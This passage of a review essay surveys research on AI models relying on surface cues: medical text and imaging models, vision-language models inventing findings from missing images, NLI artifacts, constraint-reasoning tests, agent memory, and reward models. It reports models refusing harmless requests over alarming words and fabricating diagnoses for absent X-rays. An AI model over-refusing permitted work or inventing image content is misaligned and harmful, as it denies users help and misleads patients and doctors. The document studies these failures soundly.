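In a second experiment, the researchers removed mentions of alcohol and smoking from the notes, and the model's answer about whether the patient used drugs changed in 31.7% of cases. The cue is plausible because these habits often go together, but a patient who only smokes could end up with a false record of drug use.

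Sakib and colleagues also tried a repair that does not require knowing the cue. It compares the model's leading answer partway through its computation with its leading answer at the end, and uses the difference to decide whether to push the answer in one direction. This corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers about diseases and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. But gender still changed 21.5% of the answers, and removing mentions of alcohol and smoking still changed 16.8% of those about drug use. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

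### When the label is wrong

The main suspected problem in the models above is a cue, but the label can also reflect how care is given. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real sepsis cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that many models are trained to predict. A model could perfectly predict that moment an hour ahead and still warn doctors, on average, six hours after they would have wanted to start treatment.

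*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example of a badly chosen label. US health systems used the algorithm to select patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

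Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care a year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, receives $6,000. A model that predicts both amounts exactly will rank the first patient as needier. Removing cues would not help, so developers would have to train the model to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic illnesses. They would also need such a measure to discover the problem, because the model would score perfectly when tested against actual spending.

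## Do models that answer questions about images use the image?

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. It can use the same cues as the image-only classifiers described earlier, but it can also ignore the image and answer from the wording of the question. If tennis is the usual answer to "What sport is this?", a model can do well on that question by always answering "tennis".

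Researchers call these expectations language priors. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) cites studies by Goyal and colleagues (2017) and Agrawal and colleagues (2018), which showed that models often relied on these priors and on quirks of the dataset instead of the picture.

### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without any image to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

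The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in such tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. GPT-5 wrote a report on a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan that did not exist. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

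The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including urgent ones such as heart attack and melanoma.

### Benchmark scores without images

A mirage can also lead to the right answer. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images, and defined the mirage score as the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 47.9% of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, without the images and 76.0% with them, so its mirage score is 47.9 / 76.0 = 63%. Each model's average mirage score was about 70% to 80%.

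Lucky guesses inflate these scores. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so random guessing gets 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's score to 45% (22.9 / 51.0). The effect is larger on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark whose test questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that was right 70% of the time with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even if the questions contained no clues to the answers.

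Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the improvement from adding them. This would require every mirage score to be above 50%, but their counts imply scores of 47% and 49% for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

Even so, guessing alone cannot explain the results. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered almost half of the remaining questions correctly without images.

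To test how well a model could answer from the wording alone, the researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that a model used the X-ray.

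The comparison with radiologists is a little unfair, because they had not practised on 100,000 questions written in the same style. But the small model is a good cue-only baseline. It had no access to the X-rays, so a high score on ReXVQA does not show that a model can read them.

### Why did accuracy fall when the model was told to guess?

When the prompt acknowledged that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks that the researchers tested this way. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

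Asadi and colleagues think that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the text of the question. Without that instruction, it describes a plausible image, which may lead it to use associations and patterns from the benchmark that it otherwise wouldn't. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images also rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned something about those benchmarks during training.

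This explanation is a hypothesis, because the researchers did not examine what happens inside the models. The guessing prompt also asked for a reason for the answer, so it changed more than the model's information about the image. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess, and this method will miss some of them.

### A cleaned benchmark

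Asadi and colleagues propose a different filter, called B-Clean. Every model in the comparison first answers all the questions without images and isn't told that they are missing. The researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right and test the models on the rest, this time with images. The table shows the effect on GPT-5.1, with the accuracy of random guessing calculated from the number of options.

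| Benchmark | Questions kept | Random guessing | GPT-5.1, all questions | GPT-5.1, kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 25% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 20% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 20% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

The ranking of the three models changed on two of the benchmarks. GPT-5.1 led Gemini-2.5-Pro by eight points on the original MMMU-Pro but trailed it by one point on the cleaned version.

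B-Clean deleted about three quarters of the questions, but many of these may have been sound. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), and B-Clean would delete all of those questions. The filter also keeps every question whose official answer is wrong, unless a model happens to choose that answer. The researchers warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures of ability.

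The cleaned scores are also evidence that GPT-5.1 uses images. It had answered every remaining question incorrectly without them. On MMMU-Pro it scored 67.1% with the images, whereas it would have scored 0% by repeating its earlier answers or about 25% by guessing again. On MicroVQA, however, it did worse than random guessing, so that score is little evidence that the images helped it correct an answer suggested by the text.

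### Swapped X-rays

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. Researchers can test this by keeping the question the same and changing the image.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the image with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When a model correctly answered whether a patient had a certain condition, the researchers swapped in another patient's X-ray. In one test the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. An ideal model would change none of its answers in the first test and all of them in the second.

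| Model | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both tests, so they were affected by the swap but not by the patient's condition. The first three models used the image, but about half of their answers stayed the same when the correct answer reversed.

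Errors in interpreting the images, rather than language priors, could explain many of those unchanged answers. The image-only classifier does not receive the question, yet it still kept about 40% of its answers in the opposite-answer test, presumably because it misclassified many of the new X-rays.

The text-only version of MedGemma shows again how misleading accuracy can be. It scored 55.3% overall, more than Mistral (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med (47.9%), which both received the images. In one block of questions, every condition was present, and the text-only model scored 91.8%, ahead of even Gemma-4, because it answered "yes" to more than 90% of the questions about whether a condition was present. In a more balanced block it scored 46.4%, less than a program that always answered "no". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

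Some models give the same answer for every image only when asked about certain conditions, and an overall score can hide this. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), neither Qwen2.5-VL-7B nor HuatuoGPT-7B detected the pneumothorax in any of 432 X-rays that showed one. For one of these X-rays, both models wrote that the lungs were fully expanded. The models may have processed the images and still failed to recognise the condition.

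Larger models seem to get more from the image. On pathology questions in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% with images and about 47% without, compared with 32.2% for random guessing. The images added about 21 points, even though its mirage score (accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them) would be about 69%, close to the averages of the earlier models.

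### Images that gradually disappear

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) blurred medical images or added noise in steps until only a black rectangle remained. They started with cases that a model had answered correctly and confidently, and included an "I don't know" option at each step. Of the three models tested, only MedGemma had enough such cases for the analysis.

The researchers looked for the level of image damage at which confident, correct answers became no more common than a model could achieve by always giving the same answer. At that level, MedGemma still answered rather than abstaining in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. The loss of correct answers suggests that MedGemma had been using the image, but it often failed to abstain when the image was no longer good enough. Some of those answers may still have been justified,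 since a damaged image can contain useful information.

### Heatmaps and average anatomy

Some systems show a heatmap alongside the diagnosis, which might reassure a doctor that the model used the right part of the image. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, India, compared the heatmaps of four vision-language models with areas that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays.

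The Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps") describes models whose heatmaps, on typical cases, were no more accurate than simple templates of where the condition usually appears. On atypical cases, two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, did follow the individual image.

The result on typical cases does not prove that the models ignored the patient, because when a condition is in its usual place, a template and a careful reading of the image point to the same area. Only unusual cases can distinguish the two. Since most patients are typical, an average over all of them could make a model that only knows anatomy appear to locate the disease. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an older model, GPT-4, which located conditions well when their position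 was fixed but struggled when it varied.

Removing diagnostic information made the models in the Hyderabad study worse at locating disease, according to *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* in The New Indian Express. The principal investigator suggests the models may make a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap. Two radiologists preferred MedGemma's heatmaps, although MAIRA-2's overlapped better with the marked areas. A broader heatmap can be more useful to a doctor who wants to see the surrounding tissue, so a doctor's preference is not a good test of a heatmap's accuracy.

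In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) compared heatmaps with the parts of the X-ray that affected the answer, which they found by hiding one small patch at a time. No vision-language model in the study passed their tests, and none of the heatmaps had more than 22% of its weight inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed, so the tests were not impossibly strict. These results are a reason to distrust the heatmaps, but the models may still use the right part of the image even if the heatmaps don't show it.

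### Objects reported from the background

A model can also use the image but still take a shortcut by inferring an object from its surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured this contextual bias by asking models whether an object was present in pictures that showed only its usual context.

| Type of picture | Model reported the absent object |
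|---|---|
| Object cut out, background left | 61.2% |
| Object removed and the gap filled in | 64.8% |
| Typical surroundings, object absent | 56.0% |

Cutting out an object can leave a hole shaped like the object, which might reveal the answer, but filling the hole did not lower the rate. Nothing was cut out of the third type of picture.

A model that tends to say "yes" would also produce many false reports, so it matters how often the model reports absent objects in general. The study also tested its three models on another benchmark, POPE, where half of the questions concern absent objects. The models' accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that they reported 19% to 23% of these objects. The comparison is rough because the pictures were different, but a gap this large suggests that the context caused most of the false reports.

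The researchers then trained the model to stop associating objects with their backgrounds, which lowered the rates to between 12% and 23%. In separate tests, fewer than 1% of answers changed from right to wrong.

Automated X-ray reports can contain the same kind of error when two conditions often occur together. Page (2026), in *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports*, gives the example of a model that reports fluid in the lungs whenever it detects an enlarged heart, because both are common in heart failure. A team at the University at Buffalo addresses this with a system that writes the report one region at a time and compares the original X-ray with a version with that region hidden. If the model reports the same finding for both, it probably did not get the finding from the image.

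### When an upload fails

Asadi and colleagues found that models acknowledged missing images more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than when other software called them directly. Adding a line that said there was one attachment removed this advantage. A failed upload could therefore create the conditions in which mirages are most common. For example, if a patient's photo of a mole fails to upload in a health app and no error message appears, the app may still send the model the patient's question and a note that there is one attachment.

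The patient might then read that a harmless mole is a melanoma, or that a melanoma is harmless. A false alarm would probably lead to an examination, but false reassurance might not. A doctor who saw only the answer could not recognise the mistake either, because the answer would read like a description of a real photograph. If another program copied the diagnosis into the patient's record, later doctors might rely on it too.

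Not every model answers when the image is missing. When Lotfinia and colleagues removed the X-ray, Gemma-4 declined every question about whether a condition was present. When they replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4 usually replied that the image did not show a chest. But whenever Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL or MedGemma did answer such a question about the cat photograph, it said "no", which a patient could mistake for a normal result.

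An app can check that a file has arrived before it calls the model, but this check won't catch a black picture or another patient's X-ray. Miah and colleagues tested such cases on 14 models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. Each question came with a matching image, an unrelated image of the same kind, an unrelated image of a different kind or a black image. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered despite an unsuitable image in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases. Since three quarters of the cases had an unsuitable image, a model at 75.0% answered every question that it should have declined, and the model at 57.3% answered 76% of them.

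The problem therefore persisted in models newer than those in the Mirage study. None of these studies tested the flagship models released in September 2026, so it is unclear whether they have the same problem.

Miah and colleagues also built a separate program that checks whether the image fits the question before the model's answer reaches the user. With this check, the share of cases in which an unsuitable image still got an answer fell to 7.5%. The program misclassified another 9% of cases, and in some of these it may have rejected suitable images.

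## Which surface cues mislead language models?

The text of a question contains its own cues, such as typical words, grammatical patterns and details that suggest an obvious answer. The text-only model that outscored radiologists on questions about X-rays could rely only on these cues and general knowledge.

### Labels that half the question gives away

The best-known early examples come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for the task, researchers showed crowd workers photo captions and asked them to write one sentence per label for each caption.

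In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that was given the workers' sentences but not the captions. It got 67% of the labels right on SNLI and between 52% and 54% on MultiNLI, which has more varied texts. Always choosing the most common label would get about 35% right.

The classifier could do this because the workers had used the same tricks repeatedly. Adding a word like "nobody" is a quick way to contradict a caption, so negation became a sign of contradiction. Even "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Many entailed sentences replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of an entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and general nouns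 and places like these became strong cues for entailment.

To check whether three more advanced models used the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on pairs the simple classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore overstated its ability, but 72.7% is still far better than guessing, so the model must have compared the two sentences to some extent.

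Later results are harder to interpret. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), three newer models, including BERT and RoBERTa, fell to about 35% on MultiNLI when the first sentence was missing. This drop doesn't show that the models avoid surface cues. They had learned from complete pairs, so they could give a default answer when a sentence is missing and still rely on "nobody" when both are present. Results from a harder test are also inconclusive. On the two later parts of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), RoBERTa scored about 43% with both sentences and about 42% with only the second.

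### The word-overlap rule

Models that read both sentences can still compare them superficially. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct label | Label from the overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment |
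| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Entailment |

The two pairs contain the same words, so only a model that works out who paid whom can get both right.

Ordinary training does little to push a model beyond the overlap rule. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 pairs supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, so it was right 89% of the time when it applied. In 133 of the exceptions, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by adding an exception for negation and keeping the overlap rule for everything else.

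McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which this rule and two narrower versions of it are wrong half the time. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. Where the rules gave the wrong label, accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT, the strongest of the four, got 0% when the second sentence swapped the two people. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem.

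### Grammar as a clue to the subject

The models in these early studies were small by current standards, and each learned a single task. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models rely on a subtler cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence.

"Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If this pattern is common in training data about geography and rare elsewhere, the pattern alone is enough to predict that the answer is a place. Shaib and colleagues call a pattern spuriously predictive of a subject when it is much more frequent in texts on that subject than in the data as a whole.

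To create such a link on purpose, they trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 sentences about facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. They kept the wording vague ("has a fundamental association with") so that it would not reveal the subject. They then tested the models on facts written in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject.

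They also changed the sentences in four ways to separate grammar from meaning. The table shows the changes using the question about Paris, along with the accuracy of the largest model (13 billion parameters).

| Version | Illustration | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms, same grammar | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
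| Antonyms, same grammar | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same grammar | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Same meaning, new grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The drop from 0.94 to 0.40 is the clearest evidence that the model relied on grammar, because the borrowed pattern expressed the same vague association between the same two things. The larger model did no better than the smallest one, which has 1 billion parameters and fell from 0.93 to 0.42.

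The other rows are less clear. Shaib and colleagues introduce their study with a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in this experiment random words usually prevented the correct answer, so grammar alone was not enough to produce it. The high score with antonyms is also not obviously a mistake, because "France" is a sensible guess for someone who has to complete a garbled sentence about Paris.

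The researchers then tested existing models on two tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of training examples. In Sentiment140, the models judged whether a text was positive or negative, and E-SNLI used sentence pairs like those in SNLI. The table shows the models' accuracy when the researchers replaced words with synonyms.

| Model | Sentiment140, familiar pattern | Sentiment140, unfamiliar pattern | E-SNLI, familiar pattern | E-SNLI, unfamiliar pattern |
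|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

These drops are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers did not know how often each model had seen each pattern, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered the original wording correctly and as unfamiliar if it did not. This method makes a drop likely whatever the cause, because a model that answers one phrasing of a question wrongly will probably also fail when a few words are replaced with synonyms.

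Some of the numbers may also come from very few prompts, since GPT-4o-mini's four accuracies on familiar Sentiment140 patterns are all multiples of one eighth. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks. They did not test reasoning models. They also found that links between grammar and subject can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

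### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, apparently because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials in a follow-up test by the company Opper AI.

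A correct answer to this question does not show that the model has taken the car into account. A model that recommends driving in every case would also get it right. Li and colleagues therefore ask a second question in which the constraint is gone, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. They measure how much the answer changes:

selectivity = P(drive | the car is needed) − P(drive | the car is not needed)

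A perfect model scores 1. A model that always drives scores 0, and so does one that always walks.

Their main test, CORE-100, contains 100 everyday scenarios of this type, each in two versions that differ by at most a few words. In one pair, the second version replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the answer to both. The table shows how often ten models chose the action the constraint would require, such as driving.

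| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
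| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

All ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed real ones, so a test with only real constraints would overstate their ability. Claude Opus 4.6 would get a perfect score on such a test, but its average accuracy across the versions with and without the constraint is (1.00 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91, which puts it fourth. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios to keep in the test.

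Models missed real constraints mostly when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They chose the right action in 73% of these cases, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of constraint. When the task was to have new tyres fitted to a car at a shop across the street, models recommended driving an average of only 46% of the time.

A larger test with 500 less carefully matched questions and 14 models found the same weakness. Accuracy rose from 70% when the misleading cue was strong, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door, to 84% when it was weak, such as a car wash two miles away.

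Li and colleagues tested how the distance cue and the constraint combine by calculating the probabilities that seven open models assigned to "walk" and "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that fully applied the constraint would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Qwen3-32B first preferred driving at 2 kilometres, compared with 5 kilometres for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car is optional. The constraint therefore made driving more likely but did not override the distance cue on shorter trips. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to a car wash 100 metres away, but only because it barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

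Asking for more careful reasoning did not help much. An instruction to think step by step changed selectivity by at most 0.013 in the four models tested this way. When asked to list the conditions that the goal requires, GPT-5.4 answered more questions correctly every time on the larger test (74.8%, up from 65.8%), but its selectivity on CORE-100 fell by 0.044.

### Irrelevant details and option order

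Li and colleagues tested details that, unlike the distance to the car wash, do not look relevant. They added clauses to their scenarios, such as one about the couch's light gray cover. On average, this changed how often each model chose the required action by no more than 2.3 percentage points. But the colour of a couch does not suggest a wrong answer, so this result is weak evidence of how models handle irrelevant details that do.

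Deleting a seemingly trivial word can greatly change a model's accuracy. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on yes-or-no questions about probabilities and causes, generated by a program called CLADDER. The model answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it got the question wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question, it was right in only 8% of attempts, and deleting any one of many words raised this to almost 100%.

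These are extreme examples, and the experiment apparently used GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions of this type from 74.9% to 99.1%, so it probably removes much of this sensitivity.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) and Zheng et al. (2024) found that reordering the options in a multiple-choice question could also change a model's answer. Paired questions offer some protection against this. In CORE-100, the action the constraint requires is option A in 43 scenarios and option B in 57, and the order is the same in both versions of a scenario. A model that always picked B would be right 57% of the time when the constraint applies, but its selectivity would be 0. A preference for one position therefore cannot explain the positive scores in the table, although it could have lowered some of them.

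### Harmless requests with alarming words

A single word can also trigger a refusal. If violent words mostly appear with refusals in a model's training data, the model may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

Shaib and colleagues quote an ambiguous case from OLMo-2's training data in which someone asks how to "bomb an interview" and the reference answer is a refusal. The stated reason is that deliberately failing an interview is deceptive, not that the request mentions a bomb. A model that receives only the request and the refusal cannot tell which reason applies, and the word "bomb" is the simpler cue.

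A safety test with only dangerous requests would not reveal this shortcut, just as the car-wash question alone does not reveal that a model always recommends driving. Developers could instead pair each dangerous request with a harmless one that uses the same word, and subtract the refusal rate for the harmless requests from the rate for the dangerous ones.

### Misleading patterns in an agent's memory

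Cues can also come from a model's own past work. Many AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over several steps, store notes on earlier tasks and retrieve the ones that seem relevant. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that does household chores in a simulation. When the agent has to heat food, it retrieves notes that mention the microwave, and going to the microwave is the right action. The agent may then learn to go there whenever a note mentions a microwave, even if the task is different.

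Such a pattern can outlast a single conversation and reinforce itself, because each time the agent acts on it, the agent produces another note that seems to support it.

The study tested four memory systems with three language models. It examined three sources of misleading patterns: a common cause that appears in the records (such as the type of chore), a common cause that does not (such as a user's unstated preference), and selective storage, which can link unrelated things because only some experiences enter the memory. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B on the household tasks. The last three columns show how often the model's reasoning relied on the misleading pattern.

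| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded cause | Unrecorded cause | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory made the agent more accurate but also more susceptible. Part of the increase in the last three columns is expected because an agent without memory cannot retrieve a misleading note. The researchers designed these tasks to trigger the patterns, so the percentages do not show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use.

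A proposed repair called CAMEL works on the numerical representations that a memory system uses to find relevant notes. It subtracts what notes from the same situation have in common, and ranks a note lower if its apparent relevance depends on the situation rather than the note's content. With G-Memory and Llama-4-Maverick, reliance on unrecorded causes in the household tasks fell from 57.6% to 38.3%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%.

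### Have reasoning models outgrown these failures?

Some of the failures have shrunk. The five most selective models on CORE-100 missed at most 4% of the real constraints, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the human raters. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on CLADDER from 76.3% to 91.7%. But progress is uneven. GPT-5.4 ranked ninth of ten on CORE-100, behind the older DeepSeek R1.

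A high score may also reflect contamination, meaning that the model saw the test or something very similar during training. CLADDER can generate new questions, which should prevent models from memorising the answers, but its questions follow regular patterns. For questions on collider bias (a misleading correlation that arises from how cases are selected), the answer depends only on the phrasing. It is always "no" if the question asks whether one thing affects another, and always "yes" if it asks whether one thing does *not* affect another.

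Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, to answer CLADDER's questions using features such as question length, certain phrases and the first few numbers. It was right 87% of the time. They conclude that recent models have most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from the many public copies of its questions, but the scores for individual question types do not fit this explanation very well.

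| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Counterfactuals with a definite answer | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All questions | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned the patterns, collider bias should be among its best question types, but it answered only 69.7% of those questions correctly. Both GPT models also did well on counterfactuals, where the simple features were useless. They could have learned more complex patterns, but the random forest's overall score is not evidence that they did.

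Deleting information from the questions gives mixed evidence too. When the researchers removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This may reflect CLADDER more than the models, because comparing two numbers is often enough to find the answer. It is more suspicious that the models remained 11 to 21 points above chance after the researchers deleted numbers needed to calculate the answer. Even so, a model could get some of those questions right from the phrasing or common sense.

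On CounterBench, a similar test by other researchers, every GPT model from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48% and 53%, where 50% is chance. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLADDER does not carry over. But they told the models to answer in one word, and such similar scores from models that are years apart are odd. The random forest scored 79%, so these questions contain usable surface cues too. One would want to know how people do on the same questions, and whether the wording is clear, before concluding that the models cannot reason about causes.

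Ambiguous wording is a known problem in tests of unstated constraints. While building CORE-100, Li and colleagues discarded a scenario that assumed a jewellery shop could not replace a watch battery, because many do. They dropped another because household bleach can chlorinate a pool. Their 500-question test did not have the same checks, so some of the errors it counts may be reasonable answers. Ambiguity does not explain the failures on CORE-100. Models missed 27% of its constraints that required an object to be at the destination, even though nearly all the raters agreed on the answer.

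Contamination could also hide a remaining weakness. The car-wash question is now famous, so newer models may have learned that the answer is "drive". Paired questions partly correct for this, because a model that had only learned that answer would also recommend driving when someone just wants to buy a gift card.

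## What do automated judges of writing and of people react to?

Some models judge writing or people, for example by scoring a chatbot's answers, estimating whether a student wrote an essay, flagging abusive comments or rating job applicants. Their labels are often human judgements, so two faults are possible. The judgements may be sound while the model predicts them from an irrelevant cue, or the people who supplied the labels may have been biased, so that the model learns their bias as part of the task. Fresh labels from the same people can expose the first fault but not the second, because a model that has learned their bias will do well on those labels.

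### How a reward model's preference becomes a chatbot's habit

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so chatbot developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the ideal end point of this training:

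new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r / β)

A small β lets the chatbot move far from its earlier behaviour in pursuit of a high score.

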